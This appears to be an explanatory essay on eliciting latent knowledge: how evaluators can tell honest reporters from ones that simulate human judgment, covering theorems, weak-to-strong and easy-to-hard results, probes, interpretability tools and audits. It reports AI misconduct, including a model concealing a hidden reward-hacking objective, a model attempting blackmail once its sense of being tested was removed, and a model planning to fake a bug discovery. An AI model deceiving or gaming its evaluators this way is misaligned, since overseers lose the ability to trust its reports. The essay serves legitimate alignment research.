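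### Would a safe but expensive method be good enough?

A reader of the 2021 report suggested rewarding the predictor for thinking in human concepts, so that examining it would reveal neurons for diamonds and robbers. A co-author replied that this might make it predict less well, and that a developer who skipped the reward would then have the better model. The method might still work if the drop in performance were small and developers agreed not to build the riskier models trained without this reward.

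Another reader asked whether every remedy carries such a cost, including the ones ARC preferred. The reply was that it matters which part of the system becomes more expensive. If the predictor costs $100 million and the reporter adds 10%, doubling the reporter's cost raises the total from $110 million to $120 million. If restricting the predictor to human concepts doubled the predictor's cost instead, the total would be $210 million.

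ARC insists on competitiveness because of incentives. If the plans that work best are ones people can't understand, Christiano and colleagues expect strong pressure to build AI that makes such plans, and someone may deploy it despite the risk. How much extra expense is tolerable therefore depends partly on other developers and on the law. A hospital might gladly pay double for a system it could question, but a company whose rivals skip the expense may not be able to unless a regulator requires it of all of them.

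Money may not be the only obstacle. When a reader asked whether the problem would be solved if cost didn't matter, one author guessed that helping people understand more would still fail, at least without a lot of further work, and that the counterexamples would be stranger and less obvious. ARC also didn't know of any very expensive method that would keep working however capable the AI became. The simplest way to trade some capability for safety would be to train the model to predict what people with good assistance would predict, instead of what will happen. That would limit the model to roughly what those people could work out.

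Christiano and colleagues also describe a more modest hope among some optimists, that developers could use debate or recursive reward modelling to train AI systems weak enough for people to follow, and that those systems could help find a better method before anyone needed it. The three counterexamples don't rule this out, because they concern a model that already knows things its best-assisted evaluators don't, and they don't show how soon such models will arrive. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%.

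### Must people know everything, or only enough to refuse?

The argument would be much weaker if evaluators needed only enough knowledge to reject bad plans. A reader asked Christiano whether an overseer has to understand a model completely. He answered that the overseer has to understand what facts the model knows, which is less than understanding everything the model does.

By 2021, Christiano and his co-authors were asking for even less, only correct answers to plain questions that people can already understand. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. An AI that attributed the answer to chance would be acceptable, since people have no better explanation for such choices anyway. If Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine in Bob's brain makes him say Paris, the AI would be plainly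 wrong to report that he remembered it from school. It wouldn't have to explain the machine, but it could say that something beyond human understanding had happened, and Alice would then know that the ordinary explanation was false.

For the vault, that amounts to one reliable yes or no per plan, which is far less than a course in transistor physics. But if neither the evaluators nor their assistants know the fact about transistors, they can't tell from their own knowledge whether the ordinary explanation of the video is correct.

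People could refuse every plan they don't fully understand. Christiano illustrates what they would lose with an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it and give up a large range of things AI could do for them. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 plans, people understand 400 of them, and 20 of the other 600 are harmful. Refusing all 600 avoids the 20 harmful plans but loses 580 good ones, which people could keep if they had a reporter that answered honestly.

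Refusal also protects people only if they can tell which plans they don't understand. The attack on the camera's memory works under conditions that look harmless, so the evaluators might count it among the 400.

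## Would correct labels make a model report what it knows?

Evaluators may not have to label every case. In the example of the AI that proposes 1,000 plans, people understood 400. If a reporter trained on correct labels for those 400 also answered honestly about the other 600, people could rely on its answers without understanding those plans.

In the SmartVault example, correct labels couldn't separate the direct translator from the human simulator, because the two give the same answers wherever the evaluator is right. Which one a developer gets depends on how training selects between models that fit the data equally well.

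### What a correct label rewards

A correct label rewards a true answer, while developers want an honest one, meaning the model's own best guess. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee always follows them, he will sometimes be wrong without being dishonest. Another referee, whose linesmen are always right, is also being honest when he overrules a correct call because he wrongly believes they have been bribed.

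Now suppose an infallible video review checks every decision after the match, and the referees earn a bonus for each right call. Each referee's best strategy is to make the call he thinks is most likely to be right. Rewarding truth therefore encourages honesty, even in someone whose beliefs are mistaken. Friedl and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable model with enough information to identify the right answer.

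Correct labels do what developers want in the cases that someone checks. The unchecked cases are harder, and there training differs from the methods economists use to get people to reveal private information. In some sealed-bid auctions, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so everyone does best to bid what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer hands over the object every time. A model in use usually gets no reward for an honest answer, so its training has to make it honest even without one.

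### The theorems applied to code review

Friedl and colleagues call a model *robustly capable* if it earns as much reward as possible however its circumstances change. Suppose a weather model learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". If its reward depends on the actual weather, a robustly capable model will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from other measurements.

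Their main example is the engineer who labels pieces of code as correct or faulty. The example has no figures, so the ones here are invented. The engineer labels 100 pieces correctly. Five more pieces open a file and never close it, a fault the engineer always overlooks. Another 20 pieces, which are not in the training data, have faults too subtle for the engineer, who would approve them all. The table compares an honest model that can detect all these faults with an evaluation simulator, which gives the engineer's verdict.

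| | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label on the 100 pieces labelled correctly | 100 | 100 |
| Matches the label on the 5 pieces labelled wrongly | 0 | 5 |
| Gives the right answer on the 20 hard pieces | 20 | 0 |

If the training data contains only the first 100 pieces, the two models tie. Theorem 5.2 shows that training may then produce the simulator, if the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training data but would make some elsewhere, and if the training method does not distinguish between models that are equally capable on that data. The proof constructs two goals, one that rewards true answers and one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same answers score best under both goals throughout training, so a model that has learned the second goal performs perfectly until it meets a case that the evaluator would get wrong.

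If the training data also includes the five mislabelled pieces, the honest model matches 100 of the 105 labels and the simulator matches them all. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, every robustly capable model is dishonest, because a model earns more reward by giving the evaluator's answer than by giving its own.

A model can learn an evaluator's mistake if its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the engineer overlooked unclosed files 40% of the time, "faulty" would still be the most likely verdict on such code, so the honest answer would get more reward on average. If the engineer overlooked them 60% of the time, calling the code correct would get more reward.

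The proof of Theorem 5.1 is about answers that the evaluator predictably misjudges. A model could match all 105 labels by being honest about everything except unclosed files, and would then judge the 20 hard pieces correctly. But it would need a separate exception for each of the engineer's blind spots, while a model that always predicts the engineer's verdict needs only one rule.

Suppose an AI reviewer helps the engineer label the five pieces and 12 of the 20 hard ones correctly, and the developers add all 17 to the original 100. A model that simulates the engineer alone matches only 100 of the 117 labels, so training penalises it. A model that simulates the engineer with the reviewer matches all 117, but still approves the remaining eight faulty pieces. Theorem 5.2 also applies to the engineer with the reviewer, as long as they would get some case outside training wrong.

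Friedl and colleagues use Neptune to make a similar point, that a better instrument can make a latent fact observable. Astronomers had inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody had knowingly observed it until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in 1846. Friedl and colleagues doubt, however, that evaluators will ever be able to observe every fact they care about.

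The reviewer is still worth having, because eight undetected faults are better than 20. But a search for highly rated code could keep finding the faults that both the engineer and the reviewer miss.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 5.2 shows that training *may* produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. The result depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between models that fit the data equally well. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". It would fit data from other years perfectly, so an indifferent training method might produce it too. They ignore such reporters because they expect the usual techniques for keeping models simple to rule them out. Real training is more likely to produce some models than others that fit the data equally well, so the practical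 issue is whether it favors honest ones.

Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If training favoured honesty but nobody could show this, developers would be more likely to get an honest model but would have no good reason to trust it.

Arguments from simplicity support both sides. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites evidence that neural networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If a model already has a clear representation of what people want, behaving as intended may be the simplest way to fit their feedback, even when some of that feedback is wrong.

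But honest translation can be complicated. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that represents the world as a grid of tiny cells, while people think in terms of objects. To tell whether an object is present, the direct translator has to check every cell in the pattern that makes it up. If objects consist of enough cells, this can take more computation than working out what a person would conclude from the video. Training that favoured fast reporters could then favour the human simulator.

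The theorems also don't account for ontology mismatch, which would probably make honest answers harder to get. It may even be unclear what counts as an honest answer about something the model's concepts leave out.

Theorem 5.1 also makes the demanding assumption that the model earns the highest possible training reward. Real models learn from limited data and stop before they fit it perfectly, so they may not reproduce all of an evaluator's mistakes. Experiments can measure how many they reproduce.

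### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* came from a small supervisor model that made systematic mistakes, so they resemble those in Theorem 5.1. The OpenAI team points out that with unlimited data, the larger student model should learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. With limited data, students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, sometimes when the students' initial training had used many thousands of times more computation than the supervisors'.

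The team's explanation is that a large model has already learned the relevant concepts, such as what correct code is, from *pretraining*, its initial training on a huge body of text. The labels only have to indicate which of these concepts the developers are asking about, and labels with some mistakes may be enough for that.

The team also changed the training objective to discourage imitation. Normally, training penalizes a student whenever it disagrees with a label. They added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction differs from the label. On the 22 language benchmarks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student also copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. When student and supervisor were closer in size, the extra term helped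 little or made results slightly worse.

Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones. If that trend continued, more capable models would be less likely to turn into simulators. On chess puzzles, however, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, and almost none of it with the smallest supervisors.

Students also became worse if they trained for too long. When the student was much larger than its weak supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that peak requires true labels. Stopping when the student did best on the weak labels recovered 10 points less than stopping at the true peak.

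*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for both findings. Under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree, but too much training will make it start to fit the supervisor's errors.

These results may make the problem look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, training on human writing teaches a model a lot about how people think and what they get wrong, but probably little about how a small language model goes wrong. Simulating a human evaluator may therefore be much easier than simulating the supervisors in this experiment. Second, the pretraining text contained many examples of people doing the benchmark tasks well, so the students may have learned good performance from those examples. A model could not have learned in this way to report knowledge that no person had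 written down.

### Training on easy questions

Developers can avoid wrong labels on hard cases by training only on easy cases that they can label correctly. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, using questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They sorted the questions by six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps, and by one measure of how difficult the questions were for models.

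They compared models on hard questions only, using

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained),

where "easy" and "hard" are the scores after training on easy and hard questions, and "untrained" is the same model's score with no examples at all. This differs from the performance gap recovered, which starts from the weak supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 75% before training and 78% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 80%. Measured from the supervisor's score, training recovered 90% of the gap. Measured from what the strong model could already do, it recovered 60%.

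Even by this stricter measure, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, often needed only ten examples in its prompt. Hase and colleagues think so few examples can't have taught it new science, and probably brought out knowledge it already had. Examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college-level questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

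Easy questions sometimes worked better than hard ones because people label them more accurately. In one test, easy questions worked better when 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard questions' labels were wrong. An evaluator with limited time might therefore do better to label easy questions carefully than to struggle with hard ones.

These results count against the most pessimistic reading of Theorem 5.2. A model that simulated someone with only a third-grader's knowledge would fit the third-grade labels but fail college science, and the models in this study did much better than that. But experts had also answered the hard questions, because the test couldn't be scored without their answers. A model that imitated a well-informed scientist would therefore get the same score as one that reported its own beliefs, and the experiment can't show which the models had learned to do.

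Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also couldn't rule out that some of the test questions were in the models' pretraining data. If a model has memorised the answer to a hard question, a few easy examples may be enough to make it output that answer.

### Labels from the model itself

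Human labels may contain blind spots that a model can learn to imitate, so some researchers try to do without them. This approach is called *unsupervised elicitation*. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses a method called internal coherence maximisation, which looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that the model can predict from the rest. The version for large datasets works as follows:

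1. The pretrained model labels every example, and the program resolves any contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labelled correct.
2. The program divides the examples into groups. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the others and has the model relabel that group.
3. The program resolves any new contradictions, combines the groups and repeats the process.

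If most of the model's first guesses are right, the right ones may help predict each other, while an isolated mistake is hard to predict from the other labels and tends to disappear. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method and several related ones have matched training on true labels. The paper explains their success by treating the pretrained model as a source of expectations about which answers are likely to occur together. Choosing the most coherent set of answers keeps a model from fitting accidental patterns in a few labels.

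However, false labels can also be coherent. Suppose ten of 100 claims are popular misconceptions. Labels that mark all ten as true may be about as easy to predict as labels that mark them all as false, because a model trained on human writing has also learned what people tend to believe. Without outside labels, the method doesn't specify that the labels should track truth rather than popularity.

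### Three tests of unsupervised elicitation

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test datasets are too favourable. In those datasets, truth is often the most noticeable difference between examples, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets without these advantages and tested both unsupervised methods and training on easy questions on them. Some methods prompted the model, and others read a verdict from its internal activations.

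To test what happens when something is more noticeable than truth, Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. They changed the prompt so that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within two. They suspect that a person's agreement stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense does. This resembles the human simulator, since the methods partly picked up what somebody believed about the solution instead of whether it was right.

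The failure was clearer on a dataset of political statements. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the prompt asked about accuracy, almost every method's verdicts still matched the political labels more closely than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions were some methods that combined many different readings of the model's activations.

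The next test used sequences of computer commands, some malicious. In real use, almost all commands would be safe, so a method might have few or no malicious examples to learn from. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, no method that relied on that data scored above 0.75.

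Training on a few correctly labelled easy questions from a very different subject worked better here than training on a large set of unlabelled commands, at least for the larger of two models. Canavan and colleagues trained one method on simple statements about which of two numbers was larger, with correct labels. It didn't train on the commands, so the lack of malicious examples couldn't affect it. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion.

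Some methods did as well as they had with balanced data, or better, when every mathematics solution in the training data was wrong. The same methods did much worse when every solution was right. Canavan and colleagues had expected both imbalances to hurt performance and were surprised by the first result.

The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither objectively true nor false. A good method would give confident verdicts on the mathematics and intermediate scores to the opinions. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that a method was equally decisive about both. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, although some were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. An evaluator who saw only the scores would have little indication that some of the model's verdicts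 had no factual basis.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. One combined unsupervised training with correct labels on easy questions, so that the labels might rule out irrelevant patterns. The other combined the outputs of many different predictors, hoping that at least one was correct. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

Christiano and colleagues had suggested a more cautious way to use several reporters, which was to train them in many different ways and treat a plan as problematic if *any* of them reported tampering. A human simulator is unlikely to report tampering that a person would not have noticed, so an alarm from even one reporter deserves attention. This fails if no reporter is honest about the plan, or if training has rewarded some reporters for raising alarms.

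In their 2026 tests, Canavan and colleagues did not try fine-tuning or the confidence term from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They also replaced internal coherence maximisation with a prompting technique that needs less compute, because earlier work had found the two about equally accurate. Some of their mixtures, such as sums alongside political opinions, are unrealistic. But their results show that a good score on an ordinary benchmark is weak evidence about cases that nobody can label, where a method could fail without anyone noticing.

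### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris and colleagues keep the imperfect feedback but describe its source to the model. In evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator, such as "strongly progressive" or "easily swayed by the user". The model can then learn how feedback depends on who gives it. When the model is in use, the developers replace the description with one of an ideal evaluator and hope the model will answer accordingly.

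In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on articles written from four political positions, two progressive and two conservative. They trained some models with the correct description of each article's position, some with a random one, and some with none. They then tested the models on new questions, adding the label "UNBIASED" for those trained with correct or random descriptions. Responses were even-handed 64.8% of the time for models given correct descriptions in training, 49.4% for those given random ones and 49.8% for those given none.

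The same model scored 82.0% before this training. Training on the biased articles therefore lowered the ordinary model's score by about 32 points, and describing their bias prevented 15 points of that loss, or 47%. The untrained model also refused to answer more often, which made it somewhat less useful despite its higher score. An AI model graded the responses, and a closely related model had written the training articles, so the grading may have favoured some responses. Harris and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence only of the effect's direction.

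The other experiment is closer to a test of honesty. A user answers a one-digit addition problem, and the model says whether the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and *s* for agreeing, where *s* is the evaluator's suggestibility. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. When the evaluator's suggestibility is described as 0.6, correcting the user gets more reward, and when it is described as 1.4, agreeing does. Without the description, and with values of *s* spread evenly, both replies to a wrong answer get an average reward of 1, so the model gains nothing by correcting the user.

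After training, the developers gave the model a description of an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero, which it had never seen. The model wrongly accepted users' answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions, and its accuracy was 73.8% instead of 51.5%. These are averages over nine runs that differed only in their random starting points. Six runs learned to respond strongly to the description, but the other three stayed about as agreeable as the original model.

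This is a mild test of whether a model will go beyond its evaluators. Whenever *s* was below 1, training already rewarded the model for correcting the user, so a suggestibility of zero only extended a pattern it had seen. The developers also knew the evaluator's fault and could describe it. An engineer who doesn't know that they overlook unclosed files can't describe that fault in the prompt.

A description such as "an evaluator who never makes mistakes" might cover blind spots that nobody knows about. But developers have no labels from such an evaluator, so they can't train the model on what the description means. Suppose the best evaluator in training is the engineer with the AI reviewer. If developers then tell a model that the evaluator never makes mistakes, it might report everything it knows about the code, or it might answer as a slightly more careful engineer with a slightly better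 reviewer would. Both behaviors would fit every training label equally well.

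## Can the model's internal computation supply what the evaluator lacks?

Labels can't distinguish two reporters that give the same answers, but the reporters may compute those answers differently. In the vault example, the direct translator uses what the predictor has computed about the diamond, while the human simulator uses the predicted video. Developers have the model's weights and can record its *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Both provide evidence that ratings of the answers don't. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers training on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals.

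Developers could use internals during training, to make an honest reporter more likely, or afterwards, to inspect what a finished model has computed.

### Penalties on bad reporters

For the first use, Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes. Training then minimises

labelling error + λ × penalty,

where the penalty depends on how the reporter computes its answers and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Both reporters have the same labelling error, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The builder needs a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

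A direct translator can be less complex than a human simulator. The simulator has to contain everything people know about the world and how they reason from it, while the translator needs only the definitions that connect the predictor's concepts to human ones. It needs just a few of these if developers train a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is.

The complexity penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. The human simulator's complexity depends on people, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's definitions may get longer. A predictor might represent a room as solid objects, molecules, atoms or physical fields, and the definition of "a person is in the room" could get longer at each step. Suppose a human simulator takes a billion parameters. The penalty selects the translator if translation takes ten million parameters,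 but it selects the simulator if a larger predictor needs five billion for translation.

**Computation time.** A human simulator has to reason through the whole situation to answer even one question. The direct translator can also be slow when the predictor is large, as in the example of the grid of tiny cells, but it can reuse the predictor's reasoning. This advantage could grow as predictors improve.

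The translator's speed advantage disappears if the training questions don't require difficult reasoning. Very difficult questions may not help either, because an encrypted message could be too hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this counterexample than about the others, since they can't rule out a set of training questions on which the translator would be reliably faster.

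**Dependence on late results.** Suppose the predictor takes 1,000 steps to predict a video of a robbery and has computed by step 300 that the robber takes the diamond. A direct translator can answer then, but a human simulator has to wait for the finished video, because a clue might appear near the end, such as a tear in the fake screen the robber put up. If developers deduct one point from a reporter for each predictor step it relies on, the translator loses 300 points and the simulator loses 1,000. Developers also have to deduct points for the reporter's own computation. Otherwise, a reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and redo all the work itself.

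In the counterexample, a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. By step 200, the camera is certain to show a diamond from then on, so people will believe the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen. A bad reporter could answer "the diamond is safe" as soon as it detects either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. Its penalty would be 200 points, less than the translator's. Training could produce this reporter if the shortcut saved steps on any training case.

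Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator is specific to one predictor and would produce gibberish with another, while a human simulator needs only the video. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking which predictor it is attached to and outputting nonsense for any except the one it was trained with. That check is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a physics simulation with few laws and many atoms would.

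The last penalty applies to inconsistent answers. If two recordings are nearly identical and tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only there may be simulating a person. A bad reporter could try to give consistent answers, but it might have to consider a huge number of other recordings to do so, and honest answers might then take less computation. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument against this penalty "very far from watertight". They were unsure whether any fundamental obstacle remained or only technical problems with particular methods.

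### Probes for truth

Most experiments have taken the more direct approach of looking inside a trained model for a pattern that tracks the truth. They usually use a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without any labels. They turned each question into two opposing statements, one for each answer. If the probe gives these statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, training minimises

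(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes the probe for giving 50% to everything. Two probabilities of 0.5 give a total of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Across six models and ten datasets, the probes beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. They also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to output wrong answers.

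But a probe that tracks what a character in the text believes can satisfy the formula as well as one that tracks truth, because someone who thinks a statement is true usually thinks its opposite is false. Most of the activation-reading methods that Canavan and colleagues tested on political statements had a similar problem.

Extracting what a model knows from its internal computation is easier when correct labels are available for some cases. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes on the models' middle layers usually gave the right answer even when the output was wrong. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. These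 models had learned to answer correctly when Bob's name was absent, so computing the correct answer was useful for part of their task. A model trained only to predict people's answers might not compute the correct answer at all.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the vault scenario. Each example in its four datasets has several measurements of whether some event occurred, and all of them can wrongly indicate that it did. A detector can learn from a set of trusted examples, where the measurements are right. It then has to identify which of the other examples with all-positive measurements are ones where the event really occurred. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement.

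### Classifiers that give identical answers

In a narrower version of the problem, two classifiers agree on every case anyone can label, and the evaluator must determine which one relies on the right information. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) solved a simple instance of this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT.

The goal was a classifier that could tell from a short biography whether someone was a professor or a nurse. In the training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every label right by recognising gender, and it mostly did so. On a balanced set of biographies, its predictions matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession 62% of the time.

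SHIFT has four steps:

1. Researchers train *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite the model's activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large collection. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as female pronouns.
2. They measure how much each feature affects the classifier's output on the training biographies. In this case they kept the 67 with the largest effects.
3. A person looks at the text that activates each feature and judges whether it is relevant to the task. Of the 67 features, 55 seemed to be about gender.
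4. The researchers switch off the irrelevant features.

Accuracy on profession rose from 62% to 89%, and to 93% when the researchers also retrained the classifier's last layer on the original biographies. The 93% matched the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers used no labels from cases where gender and profession pointed to different answers. They did train and interpret the features using general text, which probably mentioned some male nurses. That may not have mattered much, because a feature that responds to female pronouns should be just as easy to recognise in the training biographies.

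In the vault, failure is most likely at the step where a person judges the features. People can easily tell a feature for pronouns from one for professions. But suppose one feature is active on statements that are true, and another on statements that well-informed people consider true. In every text that a person can check, both features are active in the same places. Choosing between them would be no easier than choosing between two reporters that look alike.

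One possible solution is to trace where each feature gets its information and what the model uses it for. This could distinguish a feature that depends on the predicted location of the diamond from one that depends on the finished video, even if the two are always active together. Evaluators could also look for warning signs that are easier to recognise than truth and don't require finding the feature for truth. For example, a reporter with a feature for how clever the questioner is may reasonably use it to choose its wording, but if the feature affects whether the answer is yes or no, the reporter is probably not honest.

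### Audits for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a model that researchers at Anthropic trained to exploit biases it had learned to attribute to reward models, and to conceal this from users. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and recommended bottled water. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for, and three found its objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, it's hard to tell how much the model's internals contributed.

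A later tool, the *Jacobian lens*, revealed traces of the same objective in the activations alone. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It lists the words that a model is disposed to use, now or later, given its activations at one point in a text. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic compares the content the lens reveals to the thoughts a person can describe, as opposed to the processing that controls their posture.

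A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. To build the lens for layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change in that layer's numbers, *h*, would change the final layer's numbers for the same token and all later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*, for *t*′ ≥ *t*.

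To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and then convert the result to a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, as the model usually does with its final-layer numbers. The averaging matters because the effect in a single prompt would largely reflect what the model is about to write there.

In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" were often among the 25 highest-scoring tokens at the start of a response, even when the prompt was unrelated, such as a request to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparison model trained without the objective. An older version of the lens showed neither word for the first model, on either neutral or revealing prompts.

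The researchers also tested whether the patterns the lens detected affected behaviour. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens readings. When the researchers removed the corresponding patterns from the activations, the model called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most runs it still refused, on ethical grounds. An evaluator who saw only the original behaviour would have rated the model safer than it was.

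In one case from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to find a bug in a codebase. It failed, decided to insert one, and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception. Even a person who understood nothing about the code would have had a reason to investigate.

The lens only lists tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it can't name a concept people have no word for, and it doesn't resolve an ontology mismatch. In the vault example, it couldn't explain an attack that relies on an unknown fact about transistors. It might still show "fake", which could be enough for the owner to refuse the plan. Gurnee and colleagues also don't claim that all deceptive or strategic reasoning appears in the lens. A model may do some things so automatically that they don't show up there.

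### Asking questions about activations

An *Activation Oracle* returns sentences instead of a list of words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to take another model's activations as input, along with a question in ordinary language. The question comes with a row of placeholders. At each one, the researchers add a recorded activation **v** to the oracle's own activation **h**, after scaling it to the same length:

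**h**′ = **h** + ‖**h**‖ × **v** / ‖**v**‖.

The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to produce the words before or after the place the activations came from. The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep something secret. One group of models gave hints about a secret word without ever using it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read internals. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four such auditing tasks.

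These results are encouraging because the oracles had never been trained on activations from models fine-tuned to hide anything. But at 21% accuracy, about four answers in five were wrong, and because Karvonen and colleagues had not trained the oracles to express doubt, the oracles often answered anyway.

An Activation Oracle is similar to the reporter in the vault, and its training allows a similar failure. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and then answers as any reader of that text would. Such an oracle can score well without revealing anything the evaluator couldn't have read.

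To discourage this, they had a language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and ask a question about the second. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. The correct answer came from the second part, so no person had to know it. This method rewards an oracle for predicting what the model will write, which may differ from what the model knows.

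With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means no better than chance. The improved oracles still often made things up, but agreement between repeated answers helped identify the reliable ones. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers took ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right. But only 19.4% of cases remained, so an evaluator would get no answer for the rest.

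Bauer and colleagues add that in many settings people can learn the same thing by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. A chain of thought is readable text, like the model's output, but it is also part of how the model reaches its answer. It is currently useful but incomplete evidence, since in some cases the lens showed something the model had not written.

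### Models that resist questioning

Tests like these are only informative if the secret is hard to get by simpler means. In October 2026, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argued that existing test models are too easy. They proposed three requirements:

- *Selectivity:* the model withholds answers only where its evaluator wouldn't know them.
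- *Robustness:* it keeps withholding them when people try to extract them.
- *Retention:* it still has the knowledge, so a failure to extract it is a failure of the method.

Finke and colleagues studied a model that looks for security flaws in short pieces of code, with a much weaker model standing in for the evaluator. On the test cases meant to be hard, the stronger model originally found 71.2% of the flaws and the weaker one found 7.8%. After the researchers trained the stronger model to withhold hard flaws, it reported none of them but still reported 92.5% of the easy ones, so it would have looked competent and honest to its evaluator.

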